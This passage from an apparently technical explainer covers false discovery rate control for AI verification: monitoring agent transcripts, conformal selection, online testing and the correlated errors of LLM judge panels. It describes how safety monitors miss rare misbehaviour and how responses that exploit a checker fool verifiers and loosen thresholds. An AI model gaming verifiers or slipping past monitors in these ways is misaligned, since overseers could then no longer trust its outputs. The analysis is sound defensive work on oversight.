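The fifth candidate is the last whose p-value is within its limit, so the user accepts the first five, including the fourth, whose p-value was above its own limit. The reasoning is that if all ten candidates were false, a threshold of 0.048 would let through 0.48 of them on average, or 9.6% of the five accepted. Accepting the sixth candidate as well would raise that estimate to 14%. Bonferroni would accept only the two candidates with p-values of 0.01 or less.

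The cutoff is α × k/N, so the effect of widening the search depends on how k, the number of discoveries, changes with N. If the base rate is constant, ten times as many candidates produce about ten times as many discoveries, and the cutoff stays about the same. If the number of genuine candidates is fixed, as in a police database, k hardly changes and the cutoff shrinks roughly as 1/N, as it does with Bonferroni.

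For the ten million transcripts with 100 bad ones, a monitor that caught 90 of the bad ones at a 10% false discovery rate would raise 100 alarms. The cutoff would be 0.1 × 100 / 10,000,000, or one in a million. That is 200 times looser than Bonferroni's but still 1,000 times stricter than the original monitor's 0.1%. The procedure cannot improve a weak monitor, and with one it would flag few transcripts or none.

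### Testing patterns that an AI has proposed

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires p-values that are independent or dependent only in certain ways. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a variant that allows any kind of dependence. Its language-model agents looked for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as whether an image generator draws cats of one colour disproportionately often. When the agents relied on their own judgement, the false discovery rate was 40% to 95%, depending on the method.

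The researchers then reserved half of each agent's queries for testing the patterns it had proposed. The tests need new outputs because the outputs that suggested a pattern will nearly always seem to confirm it. The researchers expressed the results as e-values, which average at most 1 when a pattern is not real. An e-value is like the winnings of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against chance. Later evidence multiplies the e-value. With 100 possible patterns and a limit of 10%, a lone discovery needs an e-value of at least 1,000, while ten discoveries need only 100 each.

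This brought the false discovery rate down to around the 10% target but also removed 36% of the true discoveries. Madras and colleagues recovered some of them with a method called DISCO, which does not require users to fix the number of patterns in advance. They had no complete list of the models' real behaviours, so they estimated the rates by retesting each reported pattern with 100 further queries. On some tasks the false discovery rate still exceeded 10%, possibly because agents had proposed patterns too vague to test properly.

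### Candidates that arrive one at a time

A monitor often has to decide about each transcript before it has seen the rest. In procedures designed for this, each test uses up some of the allowed error, and each discovery restores some. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these procedures, including LORD++, whose threshold falls during a run without discoveries. With a 10% error limit and the paper's simulation settings, the threshold starts at about 2%. It falls to about 1 in 3 million after 1,000 candidates without a discovery, and to about 1 in 5 billion after 100,000. If only 1 transcript in 100,000 is bad, the monitor will have used up nearly all its allowed error before the first one arrives.

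LORD++ also did badly where genuine candidates were common. On four datasets, including one of people at risk of diabetes, between 25% and 69% of candidates were genuine. With the limit set at 30%, LORD++ found at most 1.2% of them.

Lu, Huo and colleagues improved on this by returning the budget spent on a candidate once someone confirms that it was genuine. Their better version found between 15% and 68% of the genuine candidates, depending on the dataset. The comparison somewhat favors this version because it could use the best of three scoring models, while LORD++ used one picked at random. It also received the true label of every candidate immediately, including those it had passed over. A monitoring team would usually learn only about the candidates it flagged, so it would have less budget to recover. In a simulation with strongly correlated blocks of ten candidates, the basic feedback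 methods exceeded their limit, and only versions designed for dependence stayed within it.

A related method deals with long sessions, in which each extra step is another chance for a false alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, which divides the likelihood of the scores so far in a failing run by their likelihood in a successful run, and raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/α. With α = 5%, the ratio must reach 20, and a run that would have succeeded has at most a 5% chance of triggering an alarm, however many steps it takes. This bound is exact only if the engineers know both score distributions. The total number of false alarms still grows with the number of runs.

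### Conformal selection

A language model's raw score is not a p-value. Conformal selection turns it into one by comparing it with the scores of candidates that people have already reviewed. For a new answer, the formula in Gui and colleagues is:

p-value = (1 + reviewed wrong answers that scored at least as high) / (1 + all reviewed answers)

If people have reviewed 999 answers and four wrong ones scored at least as high as the new answer, its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. Applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the p-values then determines which new answers to accept. The resulting limit on the false discovery rate holds for any scoring model, because a poor model leads to fewer acceptances. But the limit requires the reviewed and new answers to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference.

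Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, developed conformal selection for tasks such as choosing job applicants and drug candidates. One of their datasets, in which only 3% of the molecules were active against HIV, shows why ordinary confidence levels are not enough. When they selected the molecules that a model predicted to be active with 90% confidence, about 80% were inactive, and at 99% confidence more than 35% were. The confidence level was accurate on average across all the molecules, but most of those were inactive and never selected. Conformal selection kept the share of inactive molecules among those selected close to the chosen limit, and it found many more active molecules than Bonferroni did.

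Gui and colleagues applied it to answers from language models and to AI-written reports on chest X-rays. Doctors would receive the selected reports unchanged, and human experts would handle the rest. The limit applies to the average over many batches, so a single batch can exceed it. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes an alternative, COIN, which keeps the error rate among accepted answers below a limit with high probability.

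The number of reviewed cases limits how strict the method can be, because with n reviewed cases the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). To reach the one-in-a-million cutoff for the transcripts, staff would first have to review about a million of them. Jin and Candès ran into the same limit and compared their method with Bonferroni on only 1,000 molecules, because their data could not support a stricter threshold. Conformal selection is therefore practical for picking sound answers out of a few thousand, but not for finding very rare misbehaviour.

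### When the data change or candidates exploit the checker

All of these guarantees depend on f staying at the value the engineers measured. Suppose a selection contains 90 genuine candidates and 10 false ones. If f doubles, 20 will be false, or 18% of the selection, and if f rises tenfold, more than half will be false. In practice, GPT-5.1's false positive rate on references nearly doubled when the papers were more recent.

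Measurements of a verifier's errors can also become useless when a new model writes the answers. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) reports a calibration method that estimated wrong acceptances accurately for Llama-3-8B but underestimated wrong rejections by about 53 percentage points. With Mistral-7B, the verifier's main fault was accepting wrong answers, which it did about 71% of the time. The experiments covered only three model families.

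Candidates that exploit the checker do more damage because they get top scores, so no threshold will exclude them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers used in training, reports that responses with no real solution could fool two large open models most of the time. Two OpenAI models accepted such responses 6% to 15% of the time. In another study the review covers, simple tricks fooled verifiers that write out their judgement but not those trained only to classify.

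The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure makes this worse, because its cutoff loosens as it accepts more answers. Suppose a verifier checks 10,000 answers with a 10% limit. If 90 correct answers have p-values near zero, the procedure accepts about 100 answers and the cutoff is 0.001. If 100 wrong answers also get p-values near zero through some trick, the procedure accepts about 211 answers and the cutoff rises to 0.0021, which lets in about 21 ordinary mistakes instead of 10. About 57% of the accepted answers are then wrong, although the nominal limit is still 10%.

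### Asking more judges

If k checks must all accept a candidate, and each has a false positive rate of f with independent errors, the combined false positive rate is f^k. The earlier example of a second monitor for the ten million transcripts showed that this can greatly raise precision, but that shared errors quickly undo the gain. Raghav tried halting an agent only when both the probe and a second check, either a text classifier or a monitor, flagged the same call. With thresholds that halted at most 1 in 20 harmless sessions, the best pair caught 9 of 38 leaking sessions, while the probe alone caught 10. The second check had read the same input as the probe, so Raghav recommends one that uses different information, such as a check of the drafted reply.

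Taking a majority vote loses fewer genuine candidates than requiring unanimity, but it can lower precision. Let T_k and F_k be the shares of correct and wrong answers that a majority of k judges accepts. Iyengar proved that asking k judges instead of one lowers the precision ceiling on a task exactly when

F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

Voting does harm if it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. Adding votes makes an answer more likely to pass if most judges find it convincing, even if it is wrong, and less likely to pass if most do not. An answer that each judge has a 60% chance of accepting will pass a majority vote of nine judges 73% of the time, while one with a 40% chance will pass 27% of the time.

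Iyengar tested this with eight language-model judges, drawing one at random for each vote. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers fooled at least six of the judges.

| Going from one vote to nine | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | Multiplied by 1.05 | Multiplied by 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | Multiplied by 1.03 | Multiplied by 1.07 |
| Tasks where the precision ceiling fell or rose | Fell on 61% | Rose on 86% |
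| Change in final accuracy, in percentage points | −0.3 to +0.1 | +1.2 to +4.8 |

The extra votes lowered precision on most MATH-500 problems, but the average ceiling barely moved, so they were more wasteful than harmful. On GPQA they helped, especially when there were many answers to choose from. Even there, always using nine votes was a poor policy under a fixed budget. When each vote used as much of the budget as writing an answer, this policy scored 3.8 points below the best split between votes and answers, because it left too little for writing answers.

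### Judges from different developers

Using judges from several developers is the obvious way to make their errors more independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer. The errors had an average correlation ρ of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

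effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The result for nine judges is 2.2, and adding more similar judges could never raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Some of the shared errors may come from sentences that people also disagree about, although Kohli found that item difficulty explained little of the shortfall on the main dataset.

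The most accurate judges also share the most errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had several panels pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test for judges.

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
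| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, yet all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding the five small models to the six leading ones doubled the effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of just the three companies' models was more accurate, at 93.3%. On a second dataset, about safety, the large mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for the panel of three. Effective votes alone are therefore not enough to choose a panel.

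Using judges with different designs does not guarantee that their errors are independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between ordinary language models and models built specifically to return decisions. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that comparing the judges' answers cannot reveal every shared error. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of examples with trusted answers.

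Changing developers helps more when it separates the verifier from the model that wrote the answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks and measured how far a verifier's precision exceeded the answering model's accuracy. This gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when a model from another family checked them. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. One verifier from a different family than the answering model may therefore help more than adding several similar judges. The study used models of up to 72 billion parameters, and the benefit may be smaller for the leading models because they share errors.

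### Reviewing only the highest scores

A team that can review only B candidates can rank all the candidates and read the top B. This caps the false positives that people have to read at B, however wide the search. The table uses the earlier normal distributions with a shift of 4 standard deviations and is based on staff being able to review 1,000 transcripts.

| Transcripts | Bad transcripts | Bad ones reviewed | Share of bad ones caught | Precision |
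|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100 | 60 | 60% | 6% |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 358 | 36% | 36% |
| 100 million | 100 | 39 | 39% | 4% |

If misbehaviour grows along with traffic, precision rises sixfold because reviewers see only the most extreme cases. The monitor appears to have improved, but missed cases have risen from 40 to 642. If the number of bad transcripts stays at 100, precision falls and missed cases increase. A rise in precision under a fixed budget can therefore mean that the team needs more reviewers.

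The ranking also has to be accurate at the very top, and average measures of a monitor's performance can hide failures there. Gao cites experiments with a system called PrefixGuard in which monitors that ranked agents' runs well overall did not give useful early alerts at low false-alarm rates.

### Auditing random samples

Precision can be estimated by reviewing a random sample of flagged candidates, and the sample size needed hardly depends on N. Anthropic's vulnerability scan had 31,590 candidates that no outside firm had reviewed. Reviewing a random 400 of them would be enough to estimate the share that is real to within about 5 percentage points, and the precision of the whole scan to within about 4. At their recent pace, the firms would need about 15 days. A sample of 400 would be nearly as accurate for 30 million candidates.

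Reviewing a random sample of rejected candidates gives a good estimate of misses only if misses are reasonably common among them. If 10% of the findings that a vulnerability filter discards are real, a sample of 300 would put the figure between about 7% and 13%. The method fails for the ten million transcripts because misses can be too rare. If the monitor misses 10 bad transcripts, about one in a million unflagged transcripts is bad, so reviewing 1,000 at random would have a 0.1% chance of finding any. Even if reviewers found none, there could still be 30,000 misses. Testing the monitor on planted misbehaviour gives a much better estimate, provided it resembles real misbehaviour.

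Staff can instead sample more heavily just below the threshold, where missed cases are more likely. They then have to weight the results, so that a bad transcript from a group sampled at 1 in 100 counts as 100. This sampling provides little information about transcripts with very low monitor scores, which may include the best-hidden misbehaviour.

Random audits also defend against candidates that exploit the checker, because they ignore the score. If 3% of accepted answers use a trick, 100 random reviews have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, though the reviewer still has to recognise it. A team with time for 1,000 reviews could use 900 on the highest scores and 100 on random accepted answers. It would learn about most of the common tricks without giving up much of its search.

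### The cases compared

In the table, "fixed" means unchanged by a larger N if the candidates remain similar.

| Case | What grows with N | What stays fixed | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face searches | Chance of matching a stranger | False match rate per pair of faces | Stricter threshold | Misses rose from about 0.1% to 3–5% for the two best programs of 2021 |
| DNA searches | Expected number of coincidental matches | Random match probability | Testing further markers | Some old samples have none left |
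| Answers sampled until one passes | Chance of submitting a wrong answer, up to a limit | Precision of passing answers on each task | Limit on attempts | Loses correct answers that would have come later |
| Highest reward-model score | Amount by which the winner's score overstates its quality | Reward model's error on a given answer | Threshold that rises with n and can reject every answer | Rejected 486 good answers to stop 147 bad ones |
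| Open mathematics problems | Misstated problems solved; wrong proofs passed by an AI checker | Wrong proofs passed by Lean, at about zero | Proofs in Lean | Every proof needs formal code, and people must check each statement |
| OpenAI's monitor | False alarms to review | Precision | Very low alert rate | Unknown number of misses |
| Claude Code's classifier | Chance of a false block in a session, as calls accumulate | False-block rate per call | Second stage that reasons | Missed overreach rose from 6.6% to 17% |
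| Anthropic's vulnerability scan | True and false reports to handle | Precision, which did not fall as the scan grew | Review by outside firms | 31,590 candidates still unreviewed |
| Microsoft's vulnerability filter | False findings to remove | Share of real flaws lost at each stage | Working proof of each flaw | Lost 34 of 1,489 real flaws at that stage |
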